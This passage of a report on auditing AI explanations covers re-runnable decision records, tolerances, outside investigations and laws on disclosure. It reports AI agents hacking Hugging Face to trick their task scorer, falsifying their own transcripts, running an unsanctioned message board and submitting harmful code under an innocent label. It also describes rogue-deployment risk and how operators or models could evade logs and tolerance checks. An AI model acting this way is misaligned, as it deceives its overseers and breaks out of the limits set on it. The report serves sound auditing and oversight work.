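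### A record that an auditor can re-run

An auditor who wants to check more than who signed the letter needs a record detailed enough to repeat the calculation. Suppose the bank's language model reads the loan file and answers "refuse". An activation verbaliser then describes the activation just before that answer as "income too low for this loan", and the bank gives this as its reason. The record would need to include at least the following.

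| Item | Purpose | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights, and their number format | Identifies the model | Bank and regulator; the bank also keeps the weights |
| Full input, including hidden instructions and retrieved documents | Reproduces what the model read | Bank, encrypted |
| Sampler settings and seed, and any steering rules | Reproduces the choice of each token | Bank |
| Software versions, chip type and batch size | Limits rounding differences | Bank |
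| Hash of the verbaliser's weights, its instructions and seed, and the layer and position it described | Reproduces the explanation | Bank and regulator; the bank also keeps the verbaliser |
| The activation that the verbaliser described | Connects the explanation to the model's run | Bank |
| The answer and the letter | Shows what the bank decided and told the applicant | Bank and applicant |

When the bank makes the decision, it commits to the whole record, including the activation, and sends the commitment to the applicant and the regulator. Otherwise it could write a favorable record after the applicant complained. The bank should also declare in advance how it chooses the layer and position, or it could try many choices and report the most harmless description.

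The applicant cannot do the re-run herself, because it requires the weights, the seed and the full input, including its hidden instructions. An auditor who has all of these would proceed as follows.

1. Check the record against the commitment that the regulator holds, and the applicant's letter against the record.
2. Hash the stored weights of the model and the verbaliser, and compare the results with the recorded hashes.
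3. Run the model on the recorded input and answer, and compare the activation at the declared position with the recorded one.
4. Check that the sampler, with its recorded seed and steering rules, would have chosen each token of the answer.
5. Run the verbaliser on the recorded activation and compare its description with the reason in the letter.

In step 3, the auditor gives the model the recorded answer instead of letting it write a new one. If the model wrote even one different token, everything after it could change, and the auditor would be comparing activations from two different texts.

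If every step succeeds, the auditor has shown that the declared model and verbaliser produce the recorded answer and reason. The bank could still have decided with another model and run the declared one afterwards to fill in the record, provided that both answered "refuse". Even if the other model were cheaper, the bank would save no money because it would pay for both runs, but it might run both to hide a discriminatory model. To test whether the reason is faithful, the auditor can re-run the declared model in the same set-up with a higher income for the applicant and see whether it still refuses her.

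### Why exact re-runs fail

The order of addition can change the result in floating-point arithmetic because computers keep only a limited number of digits. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A graphics chip splits long sums among many small processors, and the order can vary with the chip, the software and the number of requests it handles together.

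These differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial services and to their own copies of two open models, always taking the most likely token. The services' outputs never exactly matched those from the researchers' copies. Even on hardware the researchers controlled, the probabilities of the first 20 tokens varied between two kinds of Nvidia chip and between software packages.

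Exact repetition is possible under stricter conditions. When Mei and colleagues scored one text at a time with software that always adds numbers in the same order, repeated runs gave results identical to the last bit. Serving many users this way would be inefficient, since throughput on the server that Cai and colleagues tested was more than eight times higher with 64 simultaneous requests than with one. The bank could instead serve the model normally, store the activation and run only the verbaliser under strict conditions. An auditor with the same type of chip and software could then reproduce the description exactly, and only the comparison of activations in step 3 would need a tolerance.

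### Tolerances and what they can hide

To set a tolerance, the auditor can run the genuine weights on every combination of chip and software that the bank declares, and allow slightly more than the largest difference. Song instead calculates the permitted error for each operation from how the hardware rounds. Each check starts from the operator's recorded inputs to that operation, so errors do not accumulate across layers. In about 3.8 million checks on five models, no honest result exceeded these limits.

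The auditor may be unable to settle a close decision. Suppose the recorded scores are 10.02 for "refuse" and 10.00 for "approve", and the auditor allows an error of 0.05 in each. The true scores could favour "refuse" by as much as 0.12 or "approve" by as much as 0.08, so the bank could have given either answer and passed. The auditor should report such a case as undecided.

An operator can also cheat within the rounding limits by making the model's attention heads skip passages to which they give very little weight, which saves computation. Song estimated that on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, this could save at most 12 to 15 per cent of the computation for texts of about 4,000 tokens, and 34 to 55 per cent for texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Checking one more intermediate value reduced the maximum savings to 6 to 8 per cent for the shorter texts and 19 to 37 per cent for the longer ones.

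Song's system also spot-checks the run, but it leaves a much larger gap. At its default settings, an operator could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass, enough to remove every mention of an embarrassing fact from a verbaliser's description. An auditor can instead check every token by re-running the whole calculation.

A dishonest bank could also search within the tolerance for a slightly altered activation that makes the verbaliser produce a more convenient description, and record that altered activation. The auditor can check for this by running the verbaliser on the recomputed activation as well. If the two descriptions give different reasons, the bank's explanation depends on rounding or tampering, and neither description deserves much confidence.

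### Storage and privacy

Storing every activation would be expensive. A model with 80 layers that passes 8,192 numbers from each layer to the next, at two bytes per number, produces about 1.3 megabytes per token. A loan file of 4,000 tokens would produce 5.2 gigabytes, and 10,000 such decisions would fill about 52 terabytes. The single activation behind the bank's explanation takes only 16 kilobytes.

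A 32-byte hash would be smaller still, but it cannot replace the activation. If the auditor's recomputed activation differs by one rounding error, its hash will be completely different, so comparing the hashes will not show whether the error was small. The bank therefore has to keep the activations themselves, at least for the positions it explains. It also has to keep old versions of the model. At two bytes per weight, each version of a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes.

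Privacy may be a bigger obstacle than storage. The record contains the applicant's whole file, and text reconstructions by Li and colleagues showed that the activation may reveal parts of it too. The commitment has to include secret random numbers, or an outsider could uncover a short, predictable record by hashing every plausible version until one matched. To reproduce the original rounding exactly, an auditor might also need to know which other customers' requests the server was handling at the time.

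If the bank deletes the file to protect the applicant, the regulator will still hold the commitment, but nobody will be able to re-run the decision. The bank could delete the file once the time for complaints has passed, or encrypt it so that an auditor can open it only with the applicant's consent.

### Evidence carried in the text itself

In *Towards Computational Provenance*, Belay (2026) asks whether generated text could carry evidence of what happened inside the model. The experiments used two small models, a simple network with 12,648 parameters and a transformer with 546,088, both trained on an arithmetic task. Each model had to go through two intermediate values to reach its answer, and two different paths could lead to the same answer. For one input, the intermediate values were 4 and then 5, and the answer was 5. When Belay replaced the 4 with 12, the second value became 13, but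 the answer was still 5.

Monitoring software recorded the intermediate values and protected the record with a secret key. After a verifier had checked the record, the first value determined which words were slightly more likely in a short report on the calculation, with a different set of words for each possible value. The report had 24 places where the software could choose among eight interchangeable words, such as "here" or "now". A detector combined the evidence from eight reports.

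Belay tested each model on 128 pairs of runs with the same prompt and answer but different paths, and then on a separate, sealed set. The detector succeeded on every pair in both sets, which shows that text can carry the information. But the evidence is only as reliable as the monitoring software, which Belay assumes nobody has tampered with. The bank could record a false value and produce the matching words if it controlled that software.

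The models were also built to have intermediate values with known meanings. Belay trained three more transformers solely to give the right answer, and all three learned the task perfectly. But in the one chosen for study, linear probes found no intermediate value that met the requirements, so Belay did not attempt the rest of the experiment. A bank that wanted to mark its letters in this way would first have to find a state in its model that meant "income too low" and show that the model's refusals depended on it.

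## What outsiders have checked in deployed systems

Outsiders have also examined explanations and reasoning from deployed systems. Researchers in an early study of Facebook had little more access than any advertiser. In the most recent cases, outsiders have worked inside the company, on terms it largely controlled.

### Facebook's reasons for showing an advertisement

Facebook users who click "Why am I seeing this?" next to an advertisement get a short explanation. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), tested these explanations by buying advertisements. Facebook advertisers define their audience by selecting from a long list of attributes, such as being a new parent or living abroad. The researchers knew which attributes they had selected, so they could compare them with the reason Facebook gave the user. Researchers use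 the same idea to test chains of thought when they plant a hint.

1. Thirty-five volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the advertisements they saw on Facebook and the explanation for each one. It collected 26,173 advertisements.
2. The researchers ran 135 campaigns of their own, promoting holidays in Saarbrücken or Nice, and aimed them at attributes that the volunteers had. They usually bid €25 per thousand views, about three times what Facebook suggested, to make sure the volunteers saw them.
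3. They compared the explanations the volunteers received with the attributes they had chosen.

Ninety-six of the campaigns reached at least one volunteer, producing 254 explanations seen by 14 people. The volunteers were mostly colleagues and relatives of the researchers, so the study cannot show how common a fault was across Facebook. But Andreou and colleagues point out that one counterexample is enough to prove that explanations do not always have a given property.

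Most explanations had two parts. The first named an attribute and stated that the advertiser had used it. The second began "There may be other reasons you're seeing this ad" and listed an age range, a gender and a location that the advertiser might have chosen. Andreou and colleagues called an explanation incorrect if the first part named something the advertiser had not used, and misleading if only the second part did. A complete explanation would list every chosen attribute that Facebook knew the user had.

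The explanations were often incomplete. Facebook named at most one attribute, however many the researchers had chosen. Its choice depended on the type of attribute and how many Facebook users had it, and it tended to name the most common one. Suppose a lender wants to reach only expatriates from one country, which Facebook lists as a behaviour. If the lender also requires that people use a mobile phone, a far more common behaviour, the explanation would probably mention the phone. That would be true, but it would leave out the more important reason, the targeting of expatriates, just as the cherry-picked counterfactual leaves out the applicant's sex.

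Some explanations were also misleading. Quartz described explanations that mentioned a location although the researchers had not specified one. Facebook responded to the worry about dishonest advertisers by saying that it reviews every advertisement before publication and aims to catch them then. This review may stop some abuses, but it does not tell a user why she saw an advertisement that passed.

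Andreou and colleagues also looked at Facebook's Ad Preferences Page, which lists what the company has inferred about each user. The page showed nothing from data brokers (companies that collect and sell personal information), although brokers supplied 45 per cent of the attributes advertisers could choose in the United States. It often didn't show which of the user's actions had led to an inference.

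The study showed whether the explanations were faithful to one part of the system, the advertiser's choice of audience. It did not cover the auction in which Facebook picks one advertisement from all those a user could see, so it does not show whether the explanations described what Facebook's own algorithm did. It also did not test model identity. The researchers worked out part of the rule for choosing which attribute to display, but this does not confirm that Facebook ran a declared method correctly.

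The same test would probably reveal less today. Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since shifted towards using AI to target advertisements, so a researcher who buys one knows less about why a particular person saw it.

### METR and the companies' internal models

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, has had much closer access. The list of assessments in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* shows how much its access depends on the operator. METR evaluated models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights are public, with no company involvement. It lists its assessments of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 as partnerships. METR accepts no payment for this work, but the companies have given it access and free use of their models.

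In May 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used those models internally. Neal & Leroy (2026), METR's legal advisers, add that METR prepared a private report for each company. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge.

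That finding concerns what the models might do, and it does not verify any company's explanation of a particular output. Some of the evidence also came from the companies' own answers to a questionnaire from METR.

The next month, METR (2026) received more direct evidence of a model's reasoning when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the raw chain of thought instead of a summary. OpenAI also updated its answers to key claims from the questionnaire. With the raw text, METR could in principle run the hint test itself.

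But METR reached the model through OpenAI's API. Without an attestation or similar evidence, it had to take OpenAI's word that this was the model customers used and that the reasoning was unedited. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. METR disclosed both conditions at the top of the post.

### Six days inside OpenAI

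In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate what the agents had done and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms they worked under. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was on contract to METR.

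They planned to spend two days at OpenAI. OpenAI invited them back for two days after their first draft to clarify how it had assembled the data, and again after their second draft to fill gaps. In total, they spent six days there and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The investigators' evidence also improved between visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received 1,196, including some they already had. OpenAI had found these with a simpler search for agents that had used a shared message board that agents had set up without permission. In all, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

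The investigators used the two sets of records to test whether the transcripts were complete. They picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Even tracing all 100 would only have shown, with 95 per cent confidence, that the transcripts covered at least about 97 per cent. Most transcripts were missing a little activity, so the investigators estimated that they captured slightly over 90 per cent of what the agents did on the board.

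This was a better check than an applicant or regulator could make on a bank's log, because the bank would normally keep only one record of each decision. It still depended on OpenAI, which supplied both sets of records. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction.

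The agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts. Even an honest operator's log can therefore be wrong if the system it describes can interfere with the recording. Hashing or signing the log later does not help. Re-running the model might not help either, because a model that read the false entry the first time would respond to it the same way again. The model must not have access to the recording software, and an auditor needs a second record to compare with the first.

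The falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot. They looked for more serious cases and found none, but could not rule out having missed some.

### Why the agents did it

The investigators had to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI had requested the last question. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned remedies.

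Wijk and colleagues concluded that an internal research model accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5 per cent. They could not query the research model to confirm that it behaved as the transcripts showed. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

They also concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the software that scored their tasks worked, so that they could trick it. The agents gave this reason in their chains of thought, and their messages and actions were consistent with it. This agreement makes the explanation more credible than the chains of thought alone would.

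The investigators did not test the explanation's faithfulness in the way a researcher could with a working model. They would have needed to remove the supposed motive, for instance by telling new agents exactly how the scorer worked, and see whether they still attacked. They also left at least one other possible cause unexplored because it was outside the agreed scope. An OpenAI researcher told them that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might have led the agents to treat requests from other agents as instructions.

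### AI agents as investigators

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. OpenAI didn't pay for the investigation but provided free use of the model, which the investigators estimated was worth roughly $400,000.

These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to favor the agent they were reading about. One, for example, did not state explicitly that an agent had acted maliciously when it submitted harmful code under an innocent description.

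GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that it could have lied in its analysis and are not confident they would have caught it. They saw no specific case of lying. They spot-checked the work but had to rely on much of it without reading the transcripts themselves.

So the outsiders' account of the agents' reasoning was itself partly an explanation by a language model that the operator had supplied. If the operator allowed the data to leave its premises, an investigator could reduce this problem by giving the same transcripts to another company's model and comparing the two accounts. If the accounts disagreed, people would still have to read enough of the transcripts to judge which was right.

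### What the investigators could publish

OpenAI had agreed that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others.

The public report opens with a statement from the investigators that, except where noted, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers cannot check that judgment.

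Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, considered the study incomplete and criticised the short time on site and the reliance on AI agents. It also quoted Greenblatt, who wrote after publication that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Wijk and colleagues were more positive about the arrangement, calling it an "excellent precedent" for outside investigations. They thanked OpenAI for sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts and answering their questions during a busy period. They also disclosed a conflict of interest that payment rules do not cover. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators after future incidents. They write that these concerns affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction,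 but that they stand by their conclusions.

### The November agreements

The next arrangement was meant to last longer. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The first three evaluate AI models and the tests and monitors used on them. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

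The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). In the table, a checkpoint is a version of the model saved during training.

| Assessor | Task | What it may see | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records, some staff | Six people for four months; two public reports |
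| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | METR sets its priorities within the run; a second assessment awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, some staff | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models; a longer assessment intended for 2027 |
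| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some of what it learns |

Apollo's task comes closest to testing faithfulness. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four things to examine, including whether reasoning relevant to subversion would be detectable. This is narrower than asking whether a chain of thought contains every influence on an answer, but it requires some of the same tests. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Apollo may send queries to intermediate checkpoints and see the available reasoning from training. Apollo could therefore plant an influence in queries to checkpoints from several stages of training and see whether the model stopped mentioning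 it.

METR can compare what OpenAI's monitors recorded with what the model did in the selected run, and Transluce can judge whether OpenAI's tests measure what the company claims. Both tasks concern whether OpenAI's tests and monitors work correctly, rather than the explanations given to customers. None of the four has the task of confirming that customers get the model OpenAI declares.

### Control over staff and publication

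OpenAI has some control over who does the assessments and whom they may talk to. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. OpenAI picks which employees Apollo can interview, though UA.News reports that Apollo may suggest candidates. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any other employee who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

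OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo because sharing it would be technically infeasible, risk security or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad.

The publication terms are similar. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions limit what readers can judge. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo verifies it independently. For example, if an employee mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, but OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo cannot report the claim. It can still disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions.

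Readers of the finished report may therefore see a conclusion without the evidence for it, and would then have to trust Apollo's judgment instead of OpenAI's. That is an improvement as long as Apollo is independent enough to displease OpenAI.

### The dispute over access

Critics compared the agreements with Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that talking to staff helps outsiders find what they have overlooked. Another critic, thezvi, objected that no assessor would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

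OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers before the announcement, and all three criticised the terms. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators of the Hugging Face attack, accused the company of quietly abandoning its September promise. thezvi reports that the three were ostensibly dismissed for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration, and worries that the dismissals will make other employees reluctant to talk to assessors.

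OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Its announcement describes the protocols as balancing deep access with security, confidentiality, oversight and independence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) quotes the company's claim that assessors will have enough evidence to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated".

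The security argument is partly convincing. Letting another person copy the weights or read all internal messages adds to the risk of a leak, and OpenAI had just suffered a serious security failure. But this does not explain every restriction, since an assessor could talk to any employee on OpenAI's premises without taking the weights away. The scope is also narrower than METR wanted. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment.

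In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo considered its access too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. It quoted Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Transluce also said its access was not comparable to an employee's. EconoTimes does not state where the assessors made these remarks, so its report is weaker evidence than the published terms.

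OpenAI promised to match the standard set by Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. Such access would let an evaluator look for evidence that nobody had thought to list in an agreement, such as a conversation between engineers about a failed test. But the term "employee-level access" does not specify who chooses the evaluators, what they may publish or whether they can run experiments on the model that customers use. The public would learn more from Anthropic's evaluators than from OpenAI's arrangement only if those evaluators had good terms on all of these points.

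### Re-running an interpretability result

The tasks OpenAI has described for the four assessors do not include repeating any of its published interpretability results. The seven questions in the August investigation did not include this either. Goodfire is best placed to try, because it will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models with its own software.

For such a test, OpenAI would have to state exactly which analysis it had run and on which model. Goodfire would then have to repeat the analysis, check it by changing the relevant activations, and publish the result even if it contradicted OpenAI's. The agreement makes OpenAI's own researchers the main audience and focuses on training runs. A model can change between training and release, so Goodfire would also have to show that the weights it had analysed were the ones OpenAI later served to customers.

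## What laws and agreements let outsiders check

The outsiders who worked inside OpenAI saw what the company had agreed to show them. A law can compel an operator to give access, but many laws require only an explanation or a record of the decision. An outsider who doubts the explanation also needs someone with the power to test it against the model.

| Law or agreement | Duty to explain | Duty to keep records | Power to test |
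|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU data protection) | To the person, after an automated decision | No specific duty to log each decision | Authorities and courts can demand the details |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | To the person, about the system's role | Automatic logs, for at least six months | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | None to individuals | Technical documentation | European Commission |
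| US credit law | Specific reasons for a refusal | 25 months | Regulators and courts |
| California SB 53 | Public reports on catastrophic risk | Unredacted reports, for five years | No audit power |
| White House accord | No legal duty | No legal duty | Outside auditors, if the companies keep their promise |

### The refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. Her case led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what a company must explain under the GDPR.

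Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score showing very good credit standing. The Vienna court handling her case saw clear signs that this information was false, because the assessment used to refuse her the contract had reached the opposite result. If the information was false, the explanation failed on model identity, meaning that it didn't describe the model behind the decision, as when a bank keeps a second model for writing its letters.

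The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose. The expert listed the personal data used, the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. CK could recalculate her score from these, but the agency could make up a formula that happened to give the right score for her. The expert therefore also wanted a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. If the list included the data behind each score, CK could try the formula on other people. A false formula that gave the right scores for hundreds of people would have to be very close to the real one.

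The Vienna court asked whether the GDPR entitles customers to enough information to check an explanation. It reasoned that the right to an explanation would otherwise be useless, because any company could supply false information.

The CJEU did not go that far, but it ruled that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" rules out an explanation of some other calculation, and the agency would have to account for any difference between the score it sent her and the one it gave the phone company. But the explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so the court held that a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough. It suggested a counterfactual, telling her how far different data would have changed the result, but CK has no way to submit the altered data and check the claim.

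The court mentioned a right to verify, but only for the personal data. CK can check that the agency has her correct address, but not whether her address lowered her score. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes the duty a little more broadly than the judgment does, as explaining how the company used her data as well as which data it used. The release is not binding.

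Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied access in such cases. The CJEU ruled that a country cannot decide such cases in advance. The company must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much of it the customer may see.

The Vienna court also asked whether the authority or court could use this material to check the explanation independently. The CJEU addressed only the decision about how much to disclose. But a court with the formula and CK's data could have an expert recalculate her score, and the GDPR lets data-protection authorities obtain any information they need for their work. To recalculate a neural network's output, either would also need the weights and settings.

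### Who can use the right

Later Austrian rulings have made it clearer who can demand such an explanation. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports on a credit agency that denied making automated decisions. The court disagreed, because other companies relied heavily on the agency's scores when deciding whether to offer a contract. An agency therefore can't avoid the duty to explain by arguing that the phone company made the final decision.

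However, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), requires an actual automated decision with a legal or similarly serious effect on the person, not just the possibility of harm. A researcher therefore cannot use this right to test a scoring system, nor can a customer use it to check the system before applying for anything.

The same court ruled in June 2026 that the general economic statistics used to calculate a score are not personal data. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* reports that customers cannot obtain these statistics through their ordinary right to see their data, but that the court left open whether a company must disclose them as part of an explanation. If companies don't have to disclose them, even a customer who knows the formula may be unable to recalculate her score.

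### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, including those that assess people's credit. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of them, partly because technical standards were late. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that credit assessment is among the postponed uses. Under the amended *Article 113*, the duties to keep logs and provide human oversight for credit assessment systems start on 2 December 2027.

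From then on, a credit-scoring system must record events automatically, and its developer and the bank that uses it must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. The logs must serve purposes such as spotting risks and monitoring the system, but for credit scoring the Act does not list what each entry must contain. A log could therefore comply without the seed, the hidden instructions or the activations that an auditor would need to re-run a decision. Six months may also be too short. CK won her first court ruling in 2019 and was still trying to enforce it when the CJEU decided her case in 2025.

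The oversight rule requires the bank's staff to be able to "correctly interpret" the system's output. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out that the Act does not state how faithful an interpretation must be or how to verify it. They argue that a saliency map would technically be enough. On that reading, a bank could even use a saliency method whose maps hardly changed when researchers randomised all of a model's weights.

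The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the decision's main elements. A bank could describe both without showing how the model arrived at its score. The right has applied since 2 August 2026, but only to decisions made with high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies credit scoring as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. An applicant refused credit before then will probably have to rely on the GDPR.

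Under the EU AI Act as passed in 2024, developers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance, so no outsider has to inspect a system before it goes on sale. National authorities can demand documentation and training data, and also source code if other ways of checking have failed. They could use these powers to test an explanation, but a loan applicant could only complain to them and could not require the test.

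### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

The Act's strongest testing power covers general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission can evaluate these models to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, and can appoint independent experts to do this. The power and the fines for refusing access have both applied since 2 August 2026. The fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

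The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what access the Commission can demand. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for the weights, the source code and access to the servers that host the model. It can also inspect and change the system's internal state while using the system, which would allow activation patching. Its access may match or exceed that of the company's own employees, which is more than OpenAI has granted its outside assessors.

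Access to the servers could also help experts confirm which model is deployed, by letting them see which weights the company loads to answer customers. The Commission can make the company switch off any logging that would record the experts' activity. This would make it harder for a company to learn the tests and prepare for them, as Meta reportedly did with Japanese regulators' searches for scam advertisements.

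When choosing experts, the Commission must consider whether they have had contracts with the company or any other provider of such models over at least the previous 12 months. Apollo Research and METR have the most relevant experience, but their existing agreements with AI companies could count against them.

This power will seldom help a refused borrower. Only the Commission can use it, and the Commission must protect business secrets, so the public may never see the evidence. A bank's own scoring model is not a general-purpose model, so this power does not cover it. If the bank uses a commercial language model to read loan files, the Commission could examine that model, but it would not learn from the evaluation what instructions the bank had added or why the bank refused a particular person.

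### Credit refusals in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has long required lenders that refuse credit to give the applicant the specific, principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. A lender cannot just tell her that her score was too low. The CFPB withdrew its 2022 circular on complex algorithms, but that did not change this rule or the official commentary that requires reasons to reflect the factors actually scored.

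But the commentary lets the lender choose how to select those reasons. One accepted method compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just qualified, and another uses the average for all applicants. Suppose she gets 20 points for income and 10 for debt. People who just qualified average 30 and 15, so she falls furthest short on income. All applicants average 28 and 22, so against them she falls furthest short on debt. Either letter would be lawful, and the lender can pick the method that gives the less awkward reasons.

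Lenders must keep the application, the information they used to evaluate it and the refusal notice for 25 months. The regulation does not list the model among these records. An applicant who doubts the reason given for a refusal can sue and ask the court to order disclosure, and regulators can examine the lender. The applicant has no right to test the model or to receive evidence that the stated reason is true.

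### State laws and the White House accord

State laws on the most advanced models deal mainly with catastrophic risks, not with decisions about individuals. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and reports on their models, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If a developer redacts a published document, it must keep the full version for five years. SB 53 dropped the outside audits that would have been required by SB 1047, an earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed. It does include civil penalties, although Seth and Sankarapu state that it dropped those too. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Proving that a statement about a model is false would still be difficult without access to the model.

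Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. These audits could cover the model's explanations only if the auditor is assigned to check them and allowed to run the model. An auditor who only reads the company's documents can confirm that the company has a procedure for producing explanations, but not that the explanations match what the model computed.

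On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so an outsider who is refused access has no legal claim under it. Auditors would need to settle who controls what they publish. A columnist in the Financial Express suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise, not the company, should decide what to withhold.

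### An inventory of 21 instruments

In a review published in May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. For each one, they asked how much access is needed to produce the evidence it accepts (A) and how much access independent evaluators can get (V). They ranked access from black-box queries, through documentation and grey-box access, to white-box access and finally inspection by the state. Their "audit gap" is the distance from V to A.

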